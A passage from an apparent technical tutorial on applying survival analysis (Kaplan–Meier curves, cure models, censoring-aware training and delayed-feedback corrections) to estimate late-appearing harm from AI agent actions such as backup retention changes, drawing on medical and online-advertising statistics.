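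For retention changes, that probability is 9.5% at 90 days, 6.3% at 30 days, 2.1% at 7 days and 0.33% at 1 day. A chart of harm by date would therefore slope down towards the present even if nothing had improved. A developer who had recently added a safeguard might well credit it with the decline.

New tools look safer than they are for the same reason. Suppose the agent has used one tool for retention changes steadily for 90 days, and the developer added a second, equally dangerous tool a week ago. The observed harm rate is 6.8% for the old tool and 1.1% for the new one. A model trained on this log would learn to choose the new tool more often, and the 2% gate would let all of that tool's calls through.

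Advertisers have the same problem with their newest clicks. In the records Yasui and colleagues analysed, 13% of purchases and other target actions came more than two weeks after the click.

In the Apache projects, the most recent releases had the least reliable labels. Falessi and colleagues removed every class labeled defect-free in the last few releases from the training data and kept the defective ones. The table shows the average change in performance compared with removing nothing.

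| Releases affected | Change in recall | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | +41% | +17% |
| Last two | +67% | −1% |
| Last three | +45% | −27% |
| Last four | +29% | −39% |

Falessi and colleagues attribute the later losses to training on less data and older data. Removing only the apparently clean cases may also have contributed, because it makes defects look more common than they are, and this distortion grows with each release. With reversibility labels, removing the week-old tool's recent "safe" labels would leave only actions that had caused harm. A developer who removes recent actions therefore has to remove them regardless of their label.

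### When an early "unsafe" label is wrong

The formulas assume that an "unsafe" label stays correct. Yasui and Kato make the corresponding assumption for purchases, where it is reasonable because nothing that happens later changes the fact that someone bought something. But an "unsafe" label depends on whether anyone can repair the damage, so an early one can turn out to be wrong. For example, a restore might fail after three hours because the backup server is down, then work the next morning. Or a software company might recover a customer's deleted records from its own copies a week later.

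Let ρ be the probability that an action shows damage during the test which the tester can't repair then, but somebody repairs later. The observed harm rate becomes πF(W) + ρ. It differs from the true rate, π, by

ρ − π(1 − F(W))

The labels make actions look too dangerous overall if ρ is larger than the probability of late harm. For overwrites, the probability of harm after 24 hours is almost zero, so even a small ρ is enough. If ρ is 2%, overwrites appear to cause irreversible harm 12% of the time instead of 10%. For retention changes, ρ would have to exceed 9.7%.

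The two errors can also cancel out in the total, so the observed rate can match the true rate even though both sets of labels are wrong.

Whether a late repair makes an "unsafe" label wrong depends on how the label is defined. If the tester limits repairs to one working day, a recovery that took a week of effort doesn't count, and the "unsafe" label was correct. If the repair took ten minutes but had to wait for a server to come back, the label should probably change. There seem to be no published measurements of ρ for agent actions, so nobody can say how often this error matters.

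### Short tests make delays look short

Testers can't rely on the average time to observed harm to tell them whether a test window is too short. That average can never exceed the window, because it leaves out harms that appear later. For example, the 16 retention changes that cause harm within 24 hours do so after an average of just under 12 hours. This makes a 24-hour test seem more than long enough, although the true mean latency is 30 days.

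Including the unfinished cases at their current age is better but still underestimates the delay. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, measured this error in AI agents, though for a different event. Some agents save answers to reuse. When the facts change, a saved answer becomes wrong, and the agent should stop using it. Zhou and colleagues counted how many more times an agent used an outdated answer before dropping it. They replayed streams of 200,000 queries with five language models. Any outdated answer still in use at the end of a stream was right-censored.

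Zhou and colleagues tested two rules, modelled on the agent-memory systems ExpeL and ACE, that count a memory's successes and failures and drop it when the failures catch up with the successes. At the end of the streams, 64% of the outdated memories were still in use under the ExpeL rule and 54% under the ACE rule. The naive mean delay treated these memories as if the agent had dropped them when the streams ended. They also calculated a mean with the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard estimator for censored data, and counted any delay above 10,000 uses as 10,000.

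| Rule | Still in use at the end | Naive mean delay | Mean delay allowing for censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL-style | 64% | 363 uses | 3,014 uses |
| ACE-style | 54% | 366 uses | 2,569 uses |

The corrected delays are seven to eight times the naive ones, and even these may be too low because of the cap at 10,000 uses. This factor doesn't transfer to reversibility labels, because the event is an agent dropping a memory and the delay is measured in uses instead of days.

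The error was also much larger for slow rules than for fast ones. Zhou and colleagues' own detector left only 6% of its outdated memories in use at the end. Its naive means ranged from 54 to 84 uses across the five models, and its corrected mean across all five was 76. The naive means therefore greatly understated the gap between the detector and the two counting rules. The corrected means on the same 156 outdated memories were 67 uses for the detector, 4,069 for the ExpeL rule and 3,949 for the ACE rule.

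## Estimating how late harmful effects arrive

To correct 24-hour labels, a tester must estimate how much harm comes after the window closes, using only the same incomplete records. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Zhou and colleagues used to correct their average delays, estimates the survival function S(t) from such records.

### Ten runs worked by hand

Suppose a tester runs the same kind of action ten times and plans to watch each run for 24 hours. Harm appears in three runs, after 1, 3 and 8 hours. Two other runs end early, at 2 and 6 hours, with no harm so far, because somebody needs the machines. The remaining five show no harm by 24 hours.

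If the tester counts the two stopped runs as safe, the harm rate is 3 in 10, or 30%, but that is right only if neither run would have caused harm later in the day. If they drop those runs, the rate is 3 in 8, or 37.5%, but they leave out that one run went two hours without harm and the other went six.

With Kaplan–Meier, the tester takes each time when harm appeared, counts the runs still under observation just before it, and calculates the share of them that showed no harm at that time. Multiplying these shares up to time t gives the estimate of S(t).

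| Time of harm | Runs under observation | Share still free of harm | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 9/10 | 90.0% |
| 3 hours | 8 | 7/8 | 78.8% |
| 8 hours | 6 | 5/6 | 65.6% |

If d harms appear at a given time among n runs under observation, S(t) is the product of (1 − d/n) over all such times up to t. The estimated probability of harm within 24 hours, πF(24 hours), is 100% − 65.6% = 34.4%. The calculation in effect gives the run stopped at 2 hours a 27% chance of causing harm by 24 hours, and the run stopped at 6 hours a 17% chance, the same chances the curve implies for any run still free of harm at those times.

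Ten runs give only an imprecise estimate of the harm rate. Greenwood's formula gives the standard error of the curve as S(t) multiplied by the square root of the sum of d/(n(n − d)), which here is 16 percentage points. A rough 95% range for the harm rate is 2% to 66%, and the estimates from all three ways of counting fall well inside it. With thousands of runs, the range shrinks but the errors of the two simple counts don't, so the choice of method starts to matter.

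The formula requires the time of each harm. If the tester checks every run on the same schedule, they can use the time of each check instead and count the harms that are new since the previous check. The curve is then correct at each check, but its shape between checks is unknown. If the schedules differ between runs, the tester needs the statistician Bruce Turnbull's extension of the method, which uses the intervals L to R.

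For most agent actions, the share that have caused harm by a few fixed times, such as one day and 30 days, is a more useful summary of the survival curve than the median. Medical papers often report the median, the time at which half the patients have had the event, but if π is 10%, the curve never falls below 90% and has no median.

### The harms a tester catches are the quick ones

The average latency of the observed harms cannot replace the curve, even after a much longer test. For the retention changes, the harms observed in a 30-day window have an average latency of only 12.5 days, while the true mean is 30 days.

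| Observation window | Share of eventual harm seen | Average latency of the harm seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.3% | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 20.8% | 3.4 days |
| 30 days | 63.2% | 12.5 days |
| 90 days | 95.0% | 25.3 days |
| 180 days | 99.8% | 29.6 days |

For exponential latencies with mean m, the average latency of the harms seen within a window W is

m − W / (e^(W/m) − 1)

When the window W is much shorter than the true mean delay m, the observed average delay is very close to W/2, whatever m is. With a 24-hour window, a true mean of 10 days gives an observed average of 11.8 hours, and a true mean of a year gives 11.99 hours. The tester has only about 16 harms to average, so the standard error is around 1.7 hours, which is too large to tell a mean of ten days from a mean of a year.

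Statisticians call a data set truncated when cases outside some range are missing from it altogether. A company's incident log is truncated because an action whose harm hasn't yet appeared has no entry. Sandbox records that include runs with no observed harm are only censored, which is much better because those runs count toward n in the Kaplan–Meier formula. A developer who has only an incident log should use the agent's own logs to list every comparable action, including those that nobody complained about.

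### When a run stops for a reason

The 34.4% figure is right only if the stopped runs had the same prospects as the ones that continued. Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2023), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*, describe independence between the event time and the censoring time as a common assumption. That assumption probably holds if the tester stopped the runs because somebody needed the machines for other work. But if the tester stopped both runs because error messages were piling up and the sandbox was running out of disk space, both might have caused harm by the evening, which would make the true figure 5 in 10.

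| Assumption about the two stopped runs | Harm within 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Neither would have caused harm | 30% |
| Same chance as the runs that continued | 34.4% |
| Twice that chance | 38.8% |
| Both would have caused harm | 50% |

Kaplan–Meier can also overstate the harm. This happens when a tester gets bored with uneventful runs and closes them early, which removes the safer ones.

The ten times don't show which row is true, because the outcomes after 2 and 6 hours don't exist. The tester should therefore report the Kaplan–Meier estimate along with the first and last rows, which bound the harm rate in this sample whatever the reason for stopping. When harm is rare, those bounds can be very wide. If the tester finds harm in 16 of 5,000 retention changes and another 200 stopped early, the bounds are 0.32% and 4.3%. The upper bound is more than thirteen times the lower one, although only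 4% of the runs stopped early.

The "reason observation ended" field helps separate suspicious stops from routine ones, especially if the tester also notes which warning signs were visible at that moment. Runs stopped for maintenance can stay in the Kaplan–Meier calculation as ordinary censored runs, so the bounds only have to cover the suspicious ones.

Testers using a sandbox can also run a check that doctors can't. They can save the sandbox's state whenever a run stops, then restart a random sample of the stopped runs and watch them to the end. If 20 restarted runs cause harm about as often as the curve implies, stopping is plausibly independent of later harm, at least roughly. If they cause harm much more often, say in 15 of the 20, stopping was itself a warning sign, and the testers can estimate the harm in the stopped runs directly from the sample. This works only if restarting preserves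 whatever was going wrong, so the saved state has to include pending jobs and the sandbox's clock.

### Separate curves for different actions

Mixing types of action can create informative censoring even when nobody stopped a run for a reason related to harm. Suppose a developer has watched 5,000 overwrites for 90 days but added the retention tool yesterday, so the 5,000 retention changes have been watched for only one day. A single Kaplan–Meier curve for all 10,000 actions falls to 94.8% within the first day and then stays flat for 89 days, because only overwrites remain and any harm they cause appears on the first day. The true share of harmful actions is 10%, but the curve gives 5.2%. It also wrongly implies that harm always appears within a day, when half of it has yet to appear.

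The remedy is to draw a separate curve for each type of action. The closest example for agents is *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), which plots survival curves for eight models. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or get two by waiting. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or take the small reward, which ended the run. The event was taking the reward early, which happened in 14,025 of 84,540 runs, or about one in six.

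The timing varied a lot between models. GPT-4o-mini's risk stayed low nearly throughout, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first two or three steps. The risk for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505 peaked early, then rose again after step 14. Someone who watched those two models for only ten steps would have seen the risk fall and might have concluded that the danger was over.

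Bogdanov and colleagues also fitted a discrete-time hazard model, which compares many conditions without a separate curve for each combination. It splits every run into one row per step. An agent that takes the reward at step 5 contributes four rows marked "no" and one marked "yes", and an agent that never takes it contributes only "no" rows. An ordinary logistic regression then estimates the odds of the event at each step, given that it hasn't happened yet:

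log(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + βx

Here h is the hazard at step t, α(t) is a separate baseline for each step, and x describes the conditions. Telling the agent to act as a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds by 8.65, and a senior persona multiplied them by 5.60. Seeing other agents' choices made no measurable difference. A tester could instead put the type of tool and its arguments in x, and can use the same regression to train a model.

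This study shows that survival methods can be applied to agent runs, but it doesn't test them on harmful effects that arrive late. The event was the agent's own choice, measured in steps, and it couldn't happen after step 20. By design, every run without an event ended at the same step. When no run stops early, Kaplan–Meier gives the same answer as simple counting, so the results don't show how well it works when runs stop early at irregular times.

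Estimating a separate curve for each tool takes many runs, and some tools are rarely used. Suppose a tester has watched 20 calls to one such tool for 30 days and seen no harm, while similar tools cause harm within 30 days 10% of the time. The 20 calls alone give an estimate of 0%, but they are too few to support it. Partial pooling adds evidence from the similar tools as if it were a certain number of extra calls, say 40. At a 10% rate, those 40 calls include 4 harms, so the combined estimate is 4/60, or 6.7%. The similar tools affect the estimate less as the tool's own record grows. The weight of 40 is a judgement here, but with enough tools a statistician can estimate it from how much their harm rates differ.

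Tools should be grouped by how they cause harm. For example, tools whose harm appears when a backup expires belong in one group, and they can share a latency distribution even if their values of π differ. Grouping tools by their 24-hour harm rates would put dangerous tools whose harm appears late with harmless ones.

### Fitting a formula to the delays

A Kaplan–Meier curve extends only as far as the longest observation. To go beyond that, or to get a smooth curve from few observed harms, the tester has to assume a formula for F(t), and three formulas are common.

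| Formula | F(t) | Hazard among actions that will cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−t/m) | Constant |
| Weibull | 1 − e^(−(t/b)^a) | Falls over time if a is below 1, rises if a is above 1 |
| Log-normal | Φ((ln t − μ)/σ) | Rises, then falls slowly |

In the Weibull distribution, the parameter a sets the shape and b sets the time scale. When a = 1, it is the exponential distribution. In the log-normal, the logarithm of the latency follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A Weibull with a > 1 might suit a slowly filling disk. A log-normal allows for a few very late harms, which affects how long a tester should watch.

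The tester finds π and the parameters of F together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the records most probable. Each record adds one term to the total:

- Harm at exactly time t: log π + log f(t)
- Harm between checks at L and R: log π + log(F(R) − F(L))
- No harm by the last clean check, L: log(1 − πF(L))

When no harm has been observed, the last expression allows for both a harmless action and one whose harm is late. Medical statisticians call this a mixture cure model, in which "cured" patients correspond to harmless actions. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) uses the Weibull version of this model for exact and right-censored times.

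Simulations by Silva-Resende and colleagues show how inaccurate such a fit can be. They generated records in which 75% of subjects never have the event, followed nobody for more than 2 time units, and used the fitted model to estimate how much follow-up would bring the survival curve within 5 percentage points of its final level. The correct answer is 2.06 time units. With 100 records, the estimates averaged 6.2 with a standard deviation of 19.8. With 10,000 records, they averaged 2.11 with a standard deviation of 0.36. The model also had the right formula, because the data were generated from a Weibull distribution, an advantage that someone fitting agent data wouldn't have.

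None of the three formulas suits harm that arrives on a schedule. If the oldest backup expires 30 days after a retention change, the hazard is zero for 30 days and then jumps. A tester who knows the date can measure time from it, but a smooth curve fitted to the first week won't reveal the jump.

### What the records cannot settle

The 24-hour labels gave only the product of π and F(W), and recording the time of each harm doesn't separate the two. If π for the retention changes were 20% instead of 10%, and F were half as large at every moment of the first day, every possible set of 24-hour records would be as probable as before. The same is true for any π between 0.33% and 100%, if F is rescaled to keep πF(t) unchanged over that day. Without an assumption about F, the records determine only πF(t), and only up to the longest follow-up.

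*A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (2023) makes the same point about patients: unless the researcher assumes a form for F, an event that happens after follow-up ends can't be distinguished from one that never happens. Likewise, an agent action that causes harm after follow-up ends looks the same as one that never does. The share of actions seen to cause harm so far is a lower limit on π, and the only upper limit is 100%.

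Assuming a formula for the latencies leaves only one combination of π and m that fits the curve exactly, but other combinations produce curves too similar to tell apart in practice. The table below gives the expected number of harms among 5,000 retention changes, assuming exponential latencies.

| π | Mean latency | By 12 hours | By 24 hours | By 30 days | By one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 days | 9.0 | 16.4 | 50 | 50 |
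| 10% | 30 days | 8.3 | 16.4 | 316 | 500 |
| 100% | 305 days | 8.2 | 16.4 | 469 | 3,492 |

On the first day, the largest difference is less than one harm, while chance alone moves the total by about four in either direction. After a year, the difference is seventyfold.

*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between a model having a unique answer in theory and the data being sufficient to estimate it. It cites a reanalysis of six cancer trials, each at an earlier and a later date. The early cure-model estimates of mean survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in an unpredictable direction. So a developer can't assume that an early estimate is too low and add a margin to correct it.

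Developers often need a "safe" label to hold only for a fixed period, such as 30 days. They can then use πF(30 days), the probability that harm appears within 30 days, instead of π. Kaplan–Meier estimates this probability directly as long as enough runs last that long. The tester has to extrapolate if the label has no time limit.

### Was the follow-up long enough?

A survival curve that has levelled off suggests that no more harm will appear. If so, the curve's final level estimates 1 − π. Statisticians call follow-up sufficient when it lasts at least as long as the longest possible latency, and they have developed several tests for this.

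Maller and Zhou proposed the first of these tests in the early 1990s. The tester measures the gap between the last observed harm and the longest observation, then counts the harms in a period of the same length that ends with the last harm. With N such harms among n runs, the tester calculates (1 − N/n)^n. A result below 0.05 counts as evidence of sufficient follow-up. In the ten-run example, the gap is 16 hours and all three harms fall within the 16 hours ending with the last harm, so the follow-up passes with a result of 0.7^10 = 0.028, based on three harms.

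The 5,000 retention changes pass the test whenever N is 3 or more. This happens if the gap between the last harm and the 24-hour mark is longer than the two preceding gaps between harms combined. Because the 16 harms arrive at an almost steady rate, the test has about a 25% chance of approving a window that misses 97% of the harm, when its error rate is supposed to be 5%. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) reports that Maller and Zhou noticed that the error rate could be too high. Xie and colleagues found a similar fault in Maller and Zhou's 1996 version of the test.

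Yuen and Musta call follow-up "practically" sufficient if no more than a small share of the eventual events, such as 1%, is still to come, which is a weaker requirement than an end to all risk. Their test estimates how fast events are still arriving at the end of the study, and the follow-up passes if the rate is low enough. In simulations, the test generally controlled errors better than older tests, but all the methods did very badly when few subjects were susceptible and censoring was heavy. The lowest susceptible share Yuen and Musta tried was 20%, and the share among an agent's actions will often be lower.

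Their test also assumes that events do not become more frequent late in the follow-up. That is reasonable for many cancers, but a backup that expires on day 30 breaks the assumption, and 29 days without harm would make the risk appear to be over.

Xie and colleagues presume the opposite, that follow-up is sufficient unless the data show otherwise. They compare the final level of the Kaplan–Meier curve with an extrapolation based on how quickly harm is slowing down. In its simplest form, with A harms in the first half of the window and B in the second, the extrapolated total is A²/(A − B). The expected counts for the retention changes, 8.26 and 8.13, give the correct total of 500. But real counts are whole numbers, and 9 and 7 give a total of about 41, while 8 and 8 give an infinite one.

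Yuen and Musta argue that researchers in doubt should presume follow-up is insufficient, because accepting a study that is too short does more damage than extending one that was already long enough. The same argument applies to reversibility labels, because if follow-up is wrongly judged sufficient, actions whose harms appear later are labeled "safe".

More records don't make up for a short follow-up. Silva-Resende and colleagues applied their test for sufficient follow-up to 30,743 men with prostate cancer, followed for up to 6.9 years. The Kaplan–Meier curve ended at 82.6% free of death from the disease, while the fitted Weibull model levelled off at 76.9%. The gap was large enough for the follow-up to fail the test. According to the model, getting within 5 percentage points of the final level would take another 1.9 years, and getting within half a point another 13.3. The short follow-up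 makes this extrapolation unreliable, so these figures are better evidence that the study was too short than of how much longer it should run.

When the data cover several types of action, each type needs its own test of whether follow-up was long enough. Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, found that requiring every group to pass separately is overly conservative and rarely detects sufficient follow-up. But a single test on mixed data is worse, because it can pass when follow-up is too short for one of the types. In the earlier example of 90-day overwrites and one-day retention changes, the flat stretch of 89 days would look like strong evidence of sufficient follow-up.

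Mudunkotuwa and colleagues put expert judgement before any of these calculations, followed by inspection of the curve and then a formal test. For agents, the expert is whoever knows when backups expire, when monthly billing runs, and when somebody next needs the quarterly report. If one of those dates falls after the end of the longest observation, the follow-up is too short for that kind of harm, regardless of the test result.

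### When no harm appears at all

Many types of action will show no harm in testing. The Kaplan–Meier curve then stays at 100%, Greenwood's formula gives a standard error of zero, and there are no latencies from which to estimate F. The rule of three gives an honest limit instead: if n independent runs show no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. It comes from asking how high the rate, q, could be before n quiet runs became a less than 5% chance:

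(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

After 300 quiet runs the limit is 1%. For ten runs the approximation gives 30%, slightly above the exact answer of 26%.

This limits πF(W), the rate of harm within the window, not π. If 10% of retention changes eventually destroy something, the tester who watches 300 of them for 24 hours still has a 37% chance of seeing no harm. Dividing the 1% limit by F(W) gives a limit on π. With the true F(W) of 3.3%, that limit is about 30%. If F is unknown, π could be as high as 100%.

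Runs that stopped early don't count in full towards n, and the simplest cautious choice is to count only runs that lasted the whole window. Near-identical runs don't count in full either. Three hundred copies of one command in one sandbox mostly repeat the same test, and they may all show no harmful effects for a reason that won't hold on another system.

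## Training on outcomes that are not yet complete

A survival curve gives one harm rate for a whole type of action. An approval gate needs a prediction for each call, so the developer has to train a model on the same incomplete records. Ordinary training counts every run with no harm so far as safe. Statisticians and online advertisers have developed several ways to avoid that error, but nobody seems to have tried them on reversibility labels.

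For the same 5,000 retention changes, the true probability of harm within a target horizon H of 30 days is 6.3%. This time the tester watches a randomly chosen half of the runs for 30 days and the other half for one day.

| | Watched for 1 day | Watched for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Harm on day 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Harm on days 2–30 | Unknown | 150 |
| Quiet at the end | 2,492 | 2,342 |

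Ordinary yes/no labels give 166 harms in 5,000 runs, or 3.3%, about half the true rate.

### A series of yes/no questions

The censored likelihood scores a model only on what the tester saw. If harm appeared at time t, the model should have given harm at that time a high probability. If a run was quiet until time c, the model should have given a high probability to "no harm by c", and its predictions for later times don't affect the score. The penalty for one run is

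- −log(π(x) f(t|x)) if harm appeared at time t
- −log S(c|x) if the run was quiet until time c

These are the same terms used to fit a latency formula to one type of action, except that π, f and S now depend on x, the description of the action. Textbooks usually write the first term as log f(t), because every subject in their examples eventually has the event.

The developer doesn't need a formula for f. They can cut the 30 days into periods and train the model to answer one question about each: if no harm has appeared so far, will it appear in this period? The answer is the hazard, h, for that period. Bogdanov and colleagues' regression on agents tempted by a small reward worked this way, and a neural network can take the regression's place. With periods that end after 1, 7 and 30 days, the runs give these answers:

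| Period | Runs quiet so far and still watched | Harms | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5,000 | 16 | 0.33% |
| Days 2–7 | 2,492 | 44 | 1.76% |
| Days 8–30 | 2,448 | 106 | 4.33% |

A run that stopped after one day supplies one answer and then drops out. It never counts as safe for days 2 to 30. The probability of staying free of harm for all 30 days is the product of the chances for each period:

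S(30 days) = (1 − 0.0033) × (1 − 0.0176) × (1 − 0.0433) = 93.7%

The probability of harm by H is therefore 6.3%, which is correct.

The training penalty is cross-entropy summed over the yes/no answers. A run that was quiet for K periods gets −log(1 − h₁) − … − log(1 − h_K), which equals −log S because S is the product of the (1 − h) factors. Minimising the penalty therefore maximises the censored likelihood, with time divided into periods, and any software that trains a yes/no classifier can do this.

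A run that stops partway through a period can bias the hazard upward. Suppose a sandbox crashes on day 20 with no harm. The tester can't answer "no" for days 8 to 30, so they leave that answer out. If they still answer "yes" for another run that shows harm on day 15, they count the harms from short runs but drop the short runs without harm, and the estimated hazard is too high. Putting boundaries at the planned stopping times avoids most of this bias, and shorter periods limit the rest. Sometimes a boundary falls between the last clean check, L, and the check that found harm, R, as in row D of the sample records. The penalty is then −log(S(L) − S(R)), which allows for the harm having occurred in either period.

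A worse failure, which is easy to miss, occurs when every run stops after one day. Nobody can then answer the second and third questions, but the model still outputs a number for each, based on its starting values or on what it learned about other tools. Before trusting a prediction, the developer should count the answers for that type of action in each period.

Like Kaplan–Meier, the method assumes that runs that stopped early had the same prospects as similar runs that continued. Adding warning signs to x, the usual statistical fix for suspicious stops, doesn't work here because the gate has to decide before the call runs, when there are no warning signs yet.

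### Chapelle's delayed-feedback model

Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) uses a similar likelihood to predict purchases, which can come up to a month after someone sees an advertisement. His method trains two models together. One predicts p, the probability that a click ever leads to a purchase, and the other predicts λ, the rate at which purchases arrive, so the mean delay is 1/λ. As Yasui and Kato present it, p is a logistic function of x, and delays follow an exponential distribution.

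For agent actions, p is the eventual-harm probability π. Putting the exponential F into the survival function 1 − πF(e), where e is the elapsed time, gives

P(quiet at e) = 1 − p + p·exp(−λe)

A mixture cure model with exponential latencies predicts two values separately for each action: the probability p that it ever causes harm, and the rate λ of the exponential delay before that harm appears. A run observed for time e without harm adds −log(1 − p + p·exp(−λe)) to the loss. A run that shows harm after a delay d adds −log p − log λ + λd.

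The share of "safe" labels that are false is also the probability that a quiet run is still going to cause harm. In the same symbols, it is

p·exp(−λe) / (1 − p + p·exp(−λe))

For retention changes, where p is 10% and 1/λ is 30 days, this probability is still 9.7% after one quiet day, so one quiet day is almost no evidence of safety. The probability falls to 3.9% after 30 quiet days and 0.55% after 90.

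Yasui and colleagues mention training the model either by gradient descent on the penalties above or by expectation maximisation. Expectation maximisation first uses the current p and λ to calculate the probability that each quiet run is nevertheless harmful. It then refits p and λ using those probabilities as labels, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

Advertisers predict with p alone. A developer whose "safe" label lasts 30 days also needs λ to calculate the relevant probability, which is p(1 − exp(−30λ)), or 6.3%.

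The exponential assumption can fail badly. Yasui and colleagues found that purchase delays rise and fall in a 24-hour cycle, because people browse more at certain hours. Harm that arrives on a schedule, such as the loss of a backup on its expiry date, fits the formula much worse. If every run is short compared with 1/λ, it is again impossible to tell rare, fast harm from common, slow harm using the records.

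Chapelle's model can also be hard to train. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, tried it on data from the shopping site Taobao but left it out of their comparison because they had trouble getting it to converge.

### Weighting the runs with known outcomes

Another approach, inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, leaves out the runs whose status at H is unknown and gives the others more weight. Each known outcome gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that the tester would still have been watching when that outcome became known.

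In the example, the tester watches every run on day 1 but only half of them after that.

| Outcome | Runs | Chance of still being watched | Weight | Weighted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm on day 1 | 16 | 100% | 1 | 16 |
| Harm on days 2–30 | 150 | 50% | 2 | 300 |
| Quiet at 30 days | 2,342 | 50% | 2 | 4,684 |
| Quiet when stopped after 1 day | 2,492 | | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 5,000, of which harmful runs account for 316, so the estimate is again 6.3%. To train a model, the developer multiplies each run's cross-entropy loss by that run's weight.

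Dropping the unknown runs and skipping the weights biases the harm rate only a little for retention changes, because few of their harms appear on day 1. The bias is much larger for overwrites. If the tester watches 5,000 overwrites on the same plan, all 500 harms appear within a day, so all are known. But only the 2,250 harmless overwrites in the long half have a known status at day 30. The apparent harm rate is therefore 500 in 2,750, or 18.2%, when the true rate is 10%.

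If every run stops before day 30, the chance that a run is still being observed on day 30 is zero, and the weight, 1/0, is undefined. No calculation can fix this, because no run shows whether an action stays harmless for 30 days. A very small chance is almost as bad, because it makes the estimate imprecise. If only 50 of the 5,000 retention changes run for the full 30 days, each gets a weight of about 100, and the estimate depends on about three late harms. Its standard error is 3.4 percentage points, more than half the rate being estimated.

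One advantage of weights over the hazard method is that if a tester stopped some runs because of error messages, the weights can correct for this without giving the gate those messages as input. The tester estimates the chance of continuing separately for runs with and without error messages, and uses the messages only to compute the weights. This works only if some of the runs with error messages continued.

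Yasui and colleagues also use weights, but they weight the early labels themselves. Their method corrects for how much of the harm has had time to appear:

- Weight of an "unsafe" label = 1 / F(e|x)
- Weight of a "safe" label = the probability that a quiet run is really harmless

Suppose the tester watches all 5,000 retention changes for just one day. F is 3.3%, so the 16 observed harms each get a weight of about 30.5 and together stand for 500. The 4,984 quiet runs each get a weight of 0.903 and together stand for 4,500. This gives the correct harm rate of 10%, but it depends on knowing F(1 day), which one-day records can't provide.

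To estimate the weights, Yasui and colleagues choose an earlier date, which they call a counterfactual deadline. They work out the label each click would have had on that date, check which labels had changed by the actual end of the data, and train two additional models on those changes. The method requires older records with longer follow-up and assumes that delays haven't changed since.

There may also be no observed harms for the method to weight. If 300 one-day tests of retention changes show no harm, the weighted count of harms is zero, even with a weight of 30.5.

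### Correcting the labels

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, change the labels instead. They train a second model, the corrector, to estimate w, the probability that a quiet case will still turn into a purchase. For an agent's action, w is the probability that a quiet run will still cause harm. If q is the main model's predicted probability of harm, a run with observed harm gets the usual penalty, −log q, and a quiet run gets

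−w log q − (1 − w) log(1 − q)

Wang and colleagues prove that, if w is correct, this penalty has the same average as one calculated from the true labels. For example, after one day, 0.33% of the retention changes have caused harm and the other 99.67% each count as 9.7% harmful, which gives a total of 0.33% + 9.67% = 10%. Unlike weighting, this method still works when no similar action has caused visible harm, if the corrector can estimate the risk from other actions.

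Developers can train the corrector with the same method of treating an earlier date as the present. Suppose a developer has three months of logs on 1 June. They list every action that was quiet on 2 May, then label each one 1 if harm appeared between 2 May and 1 June, and 0 otherwise. The corrector's inputs are the action's description and its age on 2 May. The developer then applies the trained corrector to the actions that are quiet on 1 June, using their ages on that day.

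The gap between the two dates limits what the corrector can learn, because harm that appears after 1 June counts as no harm. For a one-day-old retention change, it would learn a w of 6.1% instead of 9.7%. The corrected label for that change would mean "harm by day 31", and the label for a 20-day-old action would mean "harm by day 50". A developer who wants every label to refer to day 30 needs to use only actions that are at least 30 days old on 1 June, and count only harm that appeared by each action's 30th day.

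A wider gap misses less late harm but makes the corrector's training data older. In the advertising logs, the best gap was about a week. Wang and colleagues found that the corrector was weakest on the slowest purchases. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.87 for the fastest fifth of the missed purchases to 0.78 for the slowest fifth.

They also tried using the main model's own predictions to fill in purchases missing from the corrector's training data, but this made the results slightly worse.

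Chen and colleagues use a similar probability for models that retrain every hour. Their system records a click as "no purchase" after a short wait, then adds a second copy labelled "purchase" if one comes later. The wrong first copy stays in the data, so they weight the copies to correct for this. A developer who retrains an agent's gate less often can avoid keeping the wrong copy by using only the latest status of each action. In the hourly tests, on purchases tracked for 30 days, retraining on uncorrected early labels was worse than never updating the model, with an AUC of 0.810 compared with 0.831.

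### Learning from old actions only

The simplest correction is to train only on actions that are at least 30 days old. Their labels are complete, but the model learns nothing about a tool the developer added last week.

Yasui and Kato try to use recent actions too. They start with the ordinary penalty on all the early labels. Then, from old data, they take the cases that would have looked negative early on but turned out positive, and for each of them add

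−log q + log(1 − q)

The first part is the penalty the case should have had, and the second cancels the penalty from the wrong label. With enough old data, the total is correct on average if new cases behave like old ones.

The added term falls without limit as q approaches 1. The method diverged on real advertising data. A second version, nnDF, stops the total penalty on negative labels from falling below zero.

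### Results on purchases

Most tests of these methods use a public log of clicks from the advertising company Criteo, which tracked each click for 30 days. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three weeks of that log. The table gives their results for the simplest of four neural networks. Log loss is the average cross-entropy penalty, and a lower value means more accurate probabilities.

| Training method | AUC | Log loss | Share of the AUC gap closed |
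|---|---|---|---|
| Early labels, uncorrected | 0.8208 | 0.4505 | 0% |
| Chapelle's model | 0.8264 | 0.4378 | 24% |
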